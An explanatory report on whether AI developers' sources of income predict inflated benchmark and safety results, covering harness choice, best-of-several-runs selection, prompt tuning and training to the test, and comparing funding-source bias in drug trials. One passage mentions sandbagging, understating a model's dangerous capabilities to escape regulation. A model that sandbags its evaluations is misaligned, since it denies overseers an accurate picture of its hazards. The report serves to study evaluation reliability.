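# Do AI developers' business models predict inflated evaluation results?

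## The question, and how AI test scores are produced

When a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, it usually publishes a table of test scores. Most of these scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. For example, a benchmark might have a few hundred science questions, with the share of right answers as the score. Benchmark results can influence the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a result on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet set off the "deep learning revolution" in 2012.

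Developers run most of these tests on their models themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical document released with that model, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Developers also have a financial interest in the results. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and described benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, a way to attract customers and investors.

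That is a familiar conflict of interest, and medical researchers have long studied it in drug trials that manufacturers pay for. AI adds a complication because developers have different business models, or ways they earn or expect to earn money. A company that relies on contracts with large firms may face different pressures from one that needs to raise billions from investors. The question is whether a developer's business model predicts how far its published results, including those on safety, exceed what independent testers and users find. No study appears to have tested this directly, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how scores are produced.

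### From test to launch page

A developer starts by choosing which benchmarks to run and report. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the public ones, but outsiders cannot rerun a developer's own tests unless the developer shares them. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, labels four of the six rows on alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) in its launch table "internal". A developer may also alter a public benchmark. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software, because the reference programs did poorly on the hidden checks, and it lifted the benchmark's six-hour time limit. Both changes have sensible reasons, but they mean that Anthropic's 87.6% is not directly comparable with a score on the full set.

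Developers also choose which version of the model to test. They save many snapshots during training and can test with or without the safeguards that customers get. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable, the version most buyers get, has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards also affected outside tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5, which refused some of the testers' prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

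The harness often matters more than the version. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the prompts, tools, number of attempts and time allowed. In the most extreme recent case, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark organisation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that OpenAI supplied, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Typical effects are smaller. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 18 models on everyday tasks in five harnesses each, and the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 8.3 percentage points. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the harness shifts scores on a well-known coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

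The harness has less scope to affect scores on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, a single run has a standard error of about three points, and Epoch AI could not distinguish the differences between settings from chance.

The same test runs can produce several accurate scores, depending on how attempts are counted. *ShellBench* gave each combination of model and harness three attempts at every task. On average, a single attempt passed 42.9% of the time. The score rises to 59.9% if a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts passes, and falls to 26.5% if all three must pass.

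Developers also choose which effort setting to report, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum biases scores slightly upward. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at each of five effort levels, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points. The highest of the five measurements will average about 62.3%. Anthropic's standard procedure was to average five trials at the top effort setting, which avoids this bias. But on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it reported Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, where the model scored highest.

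A program can then grade multiple-choice answers, and coding benchmarks run the model's code against hidden tests. For open-ended answers, the grader is often another AI model, sometimes the developer's own. For example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade Claude's answers on a set of physics problems. Graders sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. When Anthropic's staff reviewed failures on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, they found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected.

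Last, the developer chooses which scores to put on the launch page and which rivals' scores to show beside them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developer had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only eight developers reran the competing models under one setup, and only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. Some scores still change in the final hours before a launch.

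There is no common standard for these steps. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A developer can therefore make a defensible choice at every step, disclose all of them in footnotes, and still report a score that nobody else obtains.

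### Three gaps between a score and what others find

Suppose the developer of an invented model, Heron, tests it on a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks and publishes a score of 80%. This is a developer-reported score. A testing organisation that neither built Heron nor sells it runs the same benchmark and gets 74%, which is an independent score. A developer-reported score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark form a matched pair. The reporting gap is the developer-reported score minus the independent score, here +6 points.

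In practice, reporting gaps can be positive or negative. Anthropic published its own Terminal-Bench 4.0 results alongside those from the public leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's results and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%, respectively. If outsiders produced the leaderboard figures, the reporting gaps are +0.5 and −2.5 percentage points. Both are within what Anthropic regards as noise, so a single pair of scores provides very little evidence.

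A large gap between published and retested scores can arise without any intent to mislead. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, rescored competing models with one fixed procedure. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the published score was about two points, up or down. But Dream-7B fell from a published 57.9% to 44.5% on a coding benchmark because its makers' script generated or cleaned up answers differently. The researchers who did the rescoring were presenting a rival model, so they also had an interest in the results. Much of this discrepancy seems avoidable with careful work. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), one carefully built harness reproduced the published score, within confidence intervals, for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs.

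Independent testers can also make mistakes. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open-weight models return errors or cut-off answers, and a tester who marks these as failures gets a score that is too low. Such mistakes mostly lower scores, so careless retesting makes an honest developer's results look inflated. As a precaution, the testing company Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews by hand any that still fail, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

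Now suppose the tester writes 500 fresh programming tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and Heron solves 65% of them in the same harness. The new-question gap is the score on the public benchmark minus the score on fresh questions, here 74 − 65 = +9. A common suspected cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers cannot always rule it out. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from papers that appeared in June 2026, the month in which its training data ends, and wrote that it had not checked for overlap. NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of questions they represent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also begun to test models on data that it keeps hidden from them.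 A new-question gap can also appear without contamination if the fresh tasks are harder than the public ones.

Finally, a software firm uses Heron, and the firm's engineers find half of Heron's changes good enough to keep. The field gap is test performance minus performance in actual use, here 74 − 50 = +24.

| Gap | What one subtracts | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting gap | Developer-reported score minus independent score, same benchmark | 80 − 74 = +6 |
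| New-question gap | Score on the public benchmark minus score on fresh questions | 74 − 65 = +9 |
| Field gap | Test performance minus performance in actual use | 74 − 50 = +24 |

The three should not be added together, because the firm's tasks are also new to Heron and the 24 points probably include some or all of the nine. The field gap is the hardest to interpret, since "passes hidden tests" and "an engineer keeps it" are different standards, and a model could fall short of the second even if its test score was accurate. The gap still matters. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, warned that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

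A positive gap always means that the developer's reported result is more favorable than the outsider's. On capability tests, the gap is the developer's score minus the outsider's. On hazard tests, where lower scores are better, it is the outsider's score minus the developer's. If Heron's developer reports that the model helps with 10% of dangerous requests and an outsider finds 25%, the reporting gap is +15 because the developer understated the hazard by 15 points. Eriksson and colleagues discuss a deliberate form of this called "sandbagging", in which a developer understates what a model can do, for instance to escape safety regulation.

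Some tests can be used to show either skill or safety. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI presented Astra's 100% score on it as an achievement, but also announced that the model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's own risk framework. Whether a high or low score on such a test favors the developer depends on which of the two it is trying to show.

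"Evaluation inflation" means any of the three gaps when it runs in the developer's favour, whether or not anyone intended it.

### How developers earn money

AI developers draw on six main sources of income.

- Enterprise contracts and usage fees. Anthropic sells Claude Enterprise to companies and charges by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Its price for Claude Fable 5.2 is $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
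- Consumer subscriptions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Pro.
- Advertising. Meta builds its own models and earns nearly all its revenue from advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and its other services.
- Open weights that support another business. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and rents out the cloud computers to run them on; Nvidia releases free models and sells chips.
- Investor money ahead of revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 with no product on sale.
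- Non-profit or state funding. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a non-profit, develops the OLMo models, and Switzerland's public technical universities released a model named Apertus in 2025.

Most large developers combine several of these business models. OpenAI offers Astra to subscribers on four ChatGPT plans, to programmers through its own interface, and to the cloud customers of Microsoft and Amazon. It has also raised very large sums from investors. All of these audiences see the same launch table, which makes it hard to attribute a flattering score to any one source of income or to classify each company under a single business model.

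### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI companies' test scores reflect the companies' financial interests may mean that published scores are inflated, that some developers inflate scores more than others, or that business model predicts which developers inflate them more. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

Suppose two developers are funded by enterprise contracts and two by investors. If all four have a reporting gap of +5, their scores are inflated, but a buyer learns nothing about the gap from a developer's business model. If the gaps are +1 and +9 for the enterprise sellers and +2 and +8 for the investor-funded developers, the developers differ, but both groups average +5, so the average gap is still unrelated to the business model. The two are related only in a case like +1 and +2 for the enterprise sellers and +8 and +9 for the others.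 Even then, a pattern among four companies could be chance, and it would have to hold for other developers before we could say that business models predict inflated scores.

A business model can predict larger reporting gaps without causing them, and without any developer intending to exaggerate. Investor-funded developers, for example, might have larger gaps because they are younger and have fewer staff to check a harness. Independent testers often reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host was the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Hosts' errors could therefore produce a positive reporting gap for a developer that gives its weights away, even if nobody exaggerated anything.

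A customer who only wants to know how much to discount a published score can use a reliable prediction without knowing why it holds. A regulator or funder who hopes to reduce score inflation by changing who pays for the testing also needs to know whether the money is part of the cause, because the change will work only if it is.

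## How a source of income could change a reported score

Money can contribute to an inflated score only if it changes what a developer does, such as which tests it runs, which results it publishes or what it trains the model to do. Economists have spent decades studying the choice of what to publish. Their best-known result suggests that a developer's income should make no difference to that choice, because buyers' suspicion of withheld results would push every developer to disclose everything.

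### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose four developers have models that score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on a benchmark that every buyer cares about. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average, 75, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 70 from the other three, so the developer with 80 publishes too, and then the one with 70 does the same. Buyers can then work out that the developer still silent scored 60.

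Economists call this process unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) attributes the general result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981, and lists eight assumptions behind it. For example, buyers must agree on a single scale of quality, disclosure must be free, and buyers must draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. These assumptions often fail. Restaurants usually have not shown customers their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to.

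AI benchmarks violate several of the assumptions. They don't rank models on a single scale, since a model can be excellent at coding and mediocre at science. A developer that publishes only its flattering results can therefore give a misleading picture even if every result is accurate. Dranove and Jin describe a similar theoretical result, in which the ratings that sellers choose to show can be systematically biased even if every rating agency is unbiased. A missing score is also ambiguous, because the developer may never have run the test.

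Buyers can see when a launch page omits a well-known benchmark, but not how many times the developer ran the benchmarks it reports. Suppose one developer ran a test once and got 80%, while another ran it ten times and published its best result, also 80%. Their launch pages would show the same score. The first developer would like to set itself apart, but it cannot prove that it ran the test only once, so unravelling never starts.

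*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) analyses a similar problem, in which a company runs tests one after another and shows a regulator only the results it chooses. The regulator may approve a product that it would have rejected if it had seen all the results.

Hidden testing can leave the regulator better off. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop early for fear of a bad result, leaving the regulator with less evidence. Herresthal found conditions under which both sides can do better with hidden testing, provided the company would not want to sell a product it knew to be bad. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, modelled a researcher whose effort nobody can observe. The researcher does extra research and ends up disclosing all of it. A rule that made developers publish every run could therefore lead them to run fewer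 tests.

### The best of several runs

The gain from reporting the best of five effort settings is one case of a general formula for how much hidden runs can add to a score. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with true average μ and standard deviation σ. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores below x, the probability that the best of k independent runs scores below x is F(x)^k, since all k runs must score below x. The average best score is μ + σ × e(k), where e(k) depends only on the number of runs. It is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The table shows the resulting inflation if σ is 2 percentage points.

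| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best run over the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

An outsider who reruns the test once can expect an average score, so publishing the best run creates a reporting gap of about this size.

The noisier a test is, the more a developer can raise a reported score by publishing only the best of several runs. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the highest and lowest of ten runs on the science benchmark GPQA can differ by as much as 10 points. If that were typical, σ would be about 3.2 points, and publishing the best of ten runs would add about 5 points. The paper's 44 practices include many other forms of selection, such as picking the harness, the random seed or the subset of questions after seeing the results.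 Testing several private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and publishing only the best is also a form of selection.

A reader who knew the number of runs could subtract the expected excess. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) showed that such a reader may learn more from the best of several results than from one random result. With normal noise, the best of ten runs varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points rather than 2. The average of all ten would be better still, at 0.6. But with exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selecting the best result makes the evidence less informative.

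Readers of launch pages usually do not know how many times a developer ran a test. A reader who thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely might subtract 1.5 points from every score. The adjusted score is then 1.5 points too low for a developer that ran the test once and 1.5 points too high for one that ran it ten times. This gives the honest developer a reason to run the test ten times as well. Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to harm the reader. They also describe a "rat race" in which researchers pay to collect extra results, readers discount them, and some of the money is wasted.

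In practice, readers may not discount enough. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment on this kind of model, found that participants playing researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators did not. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

The income a developer earns from a higher score affects how many runs are worth paying for. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, the researcher collects results until another one would cost more than it is worth. Suppose each run of a benchmark costs $2,000. Going from five runs to ten costs $10,000 and adds about 0.75 points to the expected best score. A developer that earns $5,000 from each extra point can expect about $3,750 from those runs, which is less than they cost, while one that earns $1 million per point can expect about $750,000.

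However, the returns diminish quickly. Going from ten runs to 100 adds only about 1.9 points, so if developers only selected lucky runs, even a very large difference in rewards would lead to a small difference in inflation. Larger differences between developers would have to come from choices that change how well the model actually performs on the test.

### Choosing a favorable prompt

The wording of the prompt is one such choice. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studies it in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that, for example, a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Many of these models take a prompt, a short instruction, along with the text. The usual benchmark framework, MTEB, tests each model with a single prompt per task, and developers can supply their own.

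The researchers tested six open-weight models on 11 English datasets. For each dataset, they had three language models write 15 instructions each and then removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 plausible prompts. They compared the spread of scores across these prompts with the score reported on MTEB. For most models, the reported scores tended to lie above the median, but on three datasets the BGE family's reported scores were in the lower tail.

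The choice of prompt could also change the ranking. One BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals used their defaults. The researchers could put any of the six models first by giving its rivals their worst prompts. They estimate that a developer who tries even a few prompts can gain up to 10 percentage points at almost no cost.

This shows that developers could have chosen prompts to raise their scores, but not that they did. Three of the models, all from different developers, have nearly identical default prompts, which suggests the wording came from the benchmark rather than from each developer's search for a high score. The BGE models' low scores may be due to using the same search instruction on every task, including judging the sentiment of tweets. The study covered only small models, with up to 0.6 billion parameters, and did not compare developers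 by how they earn money.

A favorable prompt is harder to detect than a lucky run because an outsider who copies the developer's prompt will reproduce the score, so there may be no reporting gap. Users who write their own prompts tend to get worse results, which adds to the field gap.

### Training towards the tested tasks

Developers can also train the model itself to do well on the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues modelled this in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. It announces how it will score models, and the developer then decides what to train for. The developer's only payoff is the published score.

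They proved that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks and leaves out some that matter, it cannot guarantee that the developer will build the best model for society. The developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set. For example, suppose a month of work can raise performance either by 4 points on the tested tasks only or by 3 points on all tasks. If users need tested and untested tasks equally, they gain 2 points on average from the first option and 3 from the second. A developer that cares only about its score still chooses the first.

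The published score is accurate in this example. Truong and colleagues assume that the model really improves at the tested tasks, so it would do just as well in an independent rerun or on fresh questions of the same kind. The problem would show up only in the field gap.

They propose that the evaluator draw tasks at random and not announce them in advance. If a developer cannot predict which tasks will count, its best strategy is to train for every task it thinks might. How well this works depends on how closely the developer's guesses match what society needs. Each round of testing also reveals some of the tasks. Using fewer tasks per round slows this but makes the scores noisier.

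Truong and colleagues explored this trade-off in a simulation based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of eight underlying skills. The developer's training drifted steadily further from what society needed over 200 rounds if the evaluator never corrected its choice of tasks, but if it did, the mismatch peaked and then shrank. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update them rarely, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

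The simulation involved no real developers, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that engineering difficulties may slow developers down. A more basic limitation is that every developer in the model wants only a high score, so the model cannot predict how developers with different business models would differ. The same limitation applies to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), in which a lab responds to a benchmark's weights by working on whatever raises the weighted score with the least effort.

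A difference can arise if developers care about users as well. Suppose a developer earns *a* for each point on the benchmark and *b* for each point of average performance in use. In the example above, the narrow option is worth 4*a* + 2*b* and the broad option 3*a* + 3*b*. The developer chooses the broad option only if *b* is greater than *a*. Business models might affect *a*, *b* and the chance that somebody exposes an inflated score.

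### A prediction for each business model

Enterprise customers can try a model on their own work before they sign a contract, and those who pay by the token can cut their spending as soon as it disappoints them. This makes *b* large, so developers that depend on enterprise customers should have smaller gaps. But the contracts are also large, and a high score may get a developer considered in the first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. Customers' experience with a product may also restrain sellers less than one would hope. Dranove and Jin note that buyers often cannot tell whether a failure was the product's fault, and a firm whose AI project fails may blame its own staff.

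If customers' own trials restrain developers, the gaps should be smaller on benchmarks that resemble customers' work, such as coding, than on those that few customers can check, such as research mathematics.

A developer funded by investors has few or no customers to disappoint, and it needs an impressive score when it raises money. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a similar example, in which a company's officers show potential investors a striking demonstration of its new technology. A funding round is also a bit like a contest with a prize. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that entrants in machine learning contests have an incentive to tune their models to the test as long as the organisers cannot tell this from real innovation. These incentives suggest larger gaps for such developers, particularly just before a funding round.

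But large investors can hire experts to examine an AI model privately, and they can sue a company that misleads them. A young company may also want to build a reputation for honesty. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which raters are accurate at first and exploit their reputation later. If developers behave the same way, the young ones would be more reliable. Some investor-funded companies publish no scores at all, so they have no gap to measure.

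Open weights make a model easy to retest. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English-French models, includes a simple game in which developers decide how much benchmark data to train on. A developer gains by contaminating its model more than its rivals do, but it loses some general ability and faces a growing risk of detection. If open weights raise that risk, developers that release them should inflate their scores less. The opposing argument is that a developer that gives its model away relies on attention to sell something else, so it gains a lot from a high rank. Retesting on the same public questions does little to expose contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will get them right again. Open weights should therefore shrink reporting gaps more than new-question gaps.

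Individual subscribers rarely run systematic tests, so they may trust a published score. This suggests that reported scores would be more inflated at developers that sell to individuals than at those that sell to enterprises. But subscribers can cancel after a month, and many may never look at a benchmark, in which case a higher score earns the developer very little.

A company that makes its money from advertising gains almost no revenue directly from a higher score on a science benchmark, which suggests little inflation. Such a company may still want high scores to recruit researchers or to reassure shareholders about its spending on AI. Non-profit and state-funded developers have nothing to sell, but they compete for grants and prestige, so they too have a reason to inflate results. Leech and colleagues point out that inflated results help academic researchers publish in leading venues.

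Since there is an argument on each side, anyone who sees the data first could explain almost any result. A fair test requires fixing the direction of each prediction in advance, comparing developers of similar size on the same benchmarks, and treating hazard tests separately.

| Main source of income | Prediction | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise contracts | Smaller gaps, especially on work that customers can check | Gaps as large as other developers', or no smaller on coding than on research mathematics |
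| Consumer subscriptions | Larger gaps than among enterprise sellers | Equal or smaller gaps |
| Advertising | Small gaps | Gaps as large as those of developers that sell access to their models |
| Open weights that support another business | Small reporting gaps | Reporting gaps that stay large when testers run the weights on their own machines |
| Investor money | Larger gaps, especially before funding rounds | Gaps no larger than other developers', with no rise before funding rounds |
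| Non-profit or state funding | Small gaps | Gaps as large as those of commercial developers |

Other differences between companies could produce the same patterns, so following one developer as its income changes would be more informative. If a company moved from investor money to enterprise contracts and its gaps stayed the same, that would be evidence against an effect of income, even if companies with these two sources of income differed on average.

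## Funding source and results in drug and nutrition research

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have studied whether a trial is more likely to favor a drug when the drug's manufacturer funds the trial. They have usually found that it is, but they disagree about why, and the reasons affect how much of the finding applies to AI.

### How researchers look for funding-source bias

Funding-source bias is a systematic difference in results or conclusions associated with who paid for the research. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) explains that researchers usually look for it by collecting many published trials of similar treatments, sorting them by reported funder, and comparing how often each group's results favor the product. Sismondo says researchers have done hundreds of these studies since the mid-1990s.

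Many of these studies record results and conclusions separately. Suppose a trial finds that a new drug lowers blood pressure by two points more than an old one, with a three-point margin of error. The difference is not statistically significant, so the result does not count as favorable, but the conclusion does if the paper recommends the new drug anyway.

Sorting trials by funder is difficult because many papers do not disclose their funding. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, therefore included an extra analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding, in case industry had paid for some of them.

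### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined much of this research in 2017. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sismondo, who co-wrote an earlier version of the review, puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

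The main measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies with favorable results divided by the same share for other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
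| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of industry-sponsored studies did. This does not mean that industry studies exaggerate a drug's effect by 27%. Nineteen papers compared effect sizes, but their findings varied, and they reported their data too differently for Cochrane to combine them. The reporting gap for an AI model measures the size of a difference, so the Cochrane figures cannot be converted into an expected gap in points.

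Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions, and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that industry studies could report favorable results anywhere from a third less often to almost three times as often as other studies. The review therefore offers little evidence on whether companies understate dangers, the closest medical parallel to inflated AI safety results.

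In individual cases, companies have understated dangers. In the workshop proceedings *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (National Academies, 2023), the public health professor David Michaels described a firm that the chemical company DuPont hired to defend its products. On that firm's recommendation, West Virginia set a drinking water limit for industrial chemicals at 150 times the level DuPont itself considered safe. But Michaels chose his examples to illustrate corporate disinformation, so they do not show how common it is.

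### Registered drug trials

*Outcome reporting among drug trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl, 2010) covers 546 trials of five types of drug, including antidepressants and cholesterol drugs. The trials came from a public register, which also lists trials that never reach a journal. Researchers had published results from 362 of the 546.

Among published trials, 85.4% of those funded by industry reported positive outcomes, compared with 50.0% of government-funded trials and 71.9% of trials with non-profit funders. Within the non-profit group, 85.0% of trials that also received industry money were positive, compared with 61.2% of those that did not.

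However, industry trials also tended to be larger and at a later stage, when a drug has already passed earlier tests, so one might expect more of them to succeed. The funding source therefore cannot explain all of the 35-point difference between industry and government trials.

### Surgery, where most early studies found no association

The findings are different in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014) lists 11 studies of industry funding in various surgical fields, and six of them found no significant association. The table shows those six.

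| Field | Papers examined | Positive, industry funding | Positive, independent funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several surgical fields | 87 | 81% | 68% |
| Orthopaedics, cartilage repair | 23 | 100% | 86% |
| Orthopaedics, manuscripts submitted to a journal | 208 | 74% | 70% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 202 | 81% | 79% |
| Plastic surgery | 63 | 74% | 64% |
| Head and neck cancer | 118 | 35% | 51% |

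Industry-funded research had a higher share of positive outcomes in five of the six studies that found no significant association, and in all five that found one. Across all 11, the median ratio of the industry-funded share to the non-industry share is about 1.16. Most of the six were too small to detect a difference as large as the one Cochrane reports. A study needs about 130 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 76%. Still, two of the larger studies found differences of only two and four percentage points, so the association may be weaker in some fields.

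The same research group then did its own study, *Industry bias in randomized controlled trials in general and abdominal surgery* (Probst, Knebel and colleagues, 2016), which found positive outcomes in 88 of 115 industry-funded trials (76.5%) and 19 of 50 others (38.0%). The risk ratio is 2.0. The paper reported an odds ratio, which compares the number of positive trials per negative trial in each group. This was about 3.3 (88/27) for industry-funded trials and 0.6 (19/31) for the others, so the odds ratio is 5.3. Odds ratios are often much larger than risk ratios from the same data, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

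The newest surgical study, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026), again found no significant association. It examined 178 hand surgery trials, only 32 of which had industry funding. The main outcome was favorable in 15 of these 32 (46.9%) and in 53 of the other 146 (36.3%). The resulting risk ratio of 1.29 is close to Cochrane's 1.27, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.84 to 1.98. The study is therefore compatible with no association and also with a larger one than Cochrane found.

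### Which company paid

All these comparisons treat industry as a single group, although companies compete with one another. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different drug. The "test drug" was the statin, or the newer statin if both drugs were statins. Across all 192 trials, industry funding made no significant difference to how often the test drug did better.

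But the makers of older drugs also pay for trials, and they want the opposite result. Bero and colleagues therefore analyzed the 95 trials with declared industry funding separately. Compared with the other trials in this group, those funded by the test drug's own maker had 20.16 times the odds of favorable results (95% confidence interval 4.37 to 92.98) and 34.55 times the odds of favorable conclusions (7.09 to 168.4).

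Suppose the test drug wins 20% of the trials that other companies pay for. An odds ratio of 20.16 would then mean that it wins about 83% of the trials its own maker pays for, and the ends of the interval would mean 52% and 96%. The association is strong even at the low end, but its size is very uncertain.

Undisclosed funding is unlikely to explain the difference in conclusions. More than a third of the 192 papers disclosed no funder. But Bero and colleagues calculated that the difference would disappear only if rival companies had funded nearly all of the trials with no disclosed funder that favored the test drug, and the drug's own maker had funded nearly all of those that did not.

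A study of AI developers could have the same flaw as the comparison across all 192 trials. It might find no difference between broad groups of developers even if there is a strong effect within each group.

### Do companies simply fund the trials they expect to win?

Companies' choices about which trials to fund could explain these results. A company knows its own drug well and has little reason to pay for a trial it expects to have a negative result. If it mostly funds trials of good drugs, most of its trials will be positive, even if every one is accurate.

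Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, tested this explanation on 183 statin trials, 146 of them industry-sponsored. They compared how far each statin lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol at each dose, rather than counting wins. They used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. For example, trials of drug A against a placebo and of drug B against a placebo provide indirect evidence about A against B.

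After accounting for drug and dose, Naci and colleagues found no clear effect of sponsorship. Industry and other trials differed by an average of 1.77 milligrams per decilitre (95% credible interval −11.12 to 7.66).

Both statin studies can be right. Suppose drugs A and B each lower cholesterol by 50 points at a high dose and 35 at a low dose. A's maker funds a trial of high-dose A against low-dose B, and A wins by 15 points. B's maker does the reverse, and B wins by 15 points. These trials would produce a very high odds ratio in Bero and colleagues' analysis, because each company's drug won the trial it funded. Naci and colleagues' method would show no bias, because both trials measured the drugs accurately.

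The real trials followed a similar pattern. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared doses that were not equivalent. Naci and colleagues found that AstraZeneca had paid for every direct comparison of its newer drug, rosuvastatin, with Pfizer's atorvastatin. Pfizer had sponsored most trials that compared atorvastatin with older statins.

Naci and colleagues argue that a higher share of favorable results should not count as bias unless the trials also misstate the size of the effect. That definition is reasonable for a doctor who can look up every drug and dose, but a doctor who reads only the two trials in the example would still get a misleading impression of which drug is better.

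The study's null result also has limits. Naci and colleagues acknowledge that their main test had little power to detect a bias, although they argue that the side-by-side comparisons make a systematic difference unlikely. Cholesterol is a laboratory measurement that leaves little room for judgment. The researchers could not run the same comparison for deaths, because industry had funded almost all the trials that measured them.

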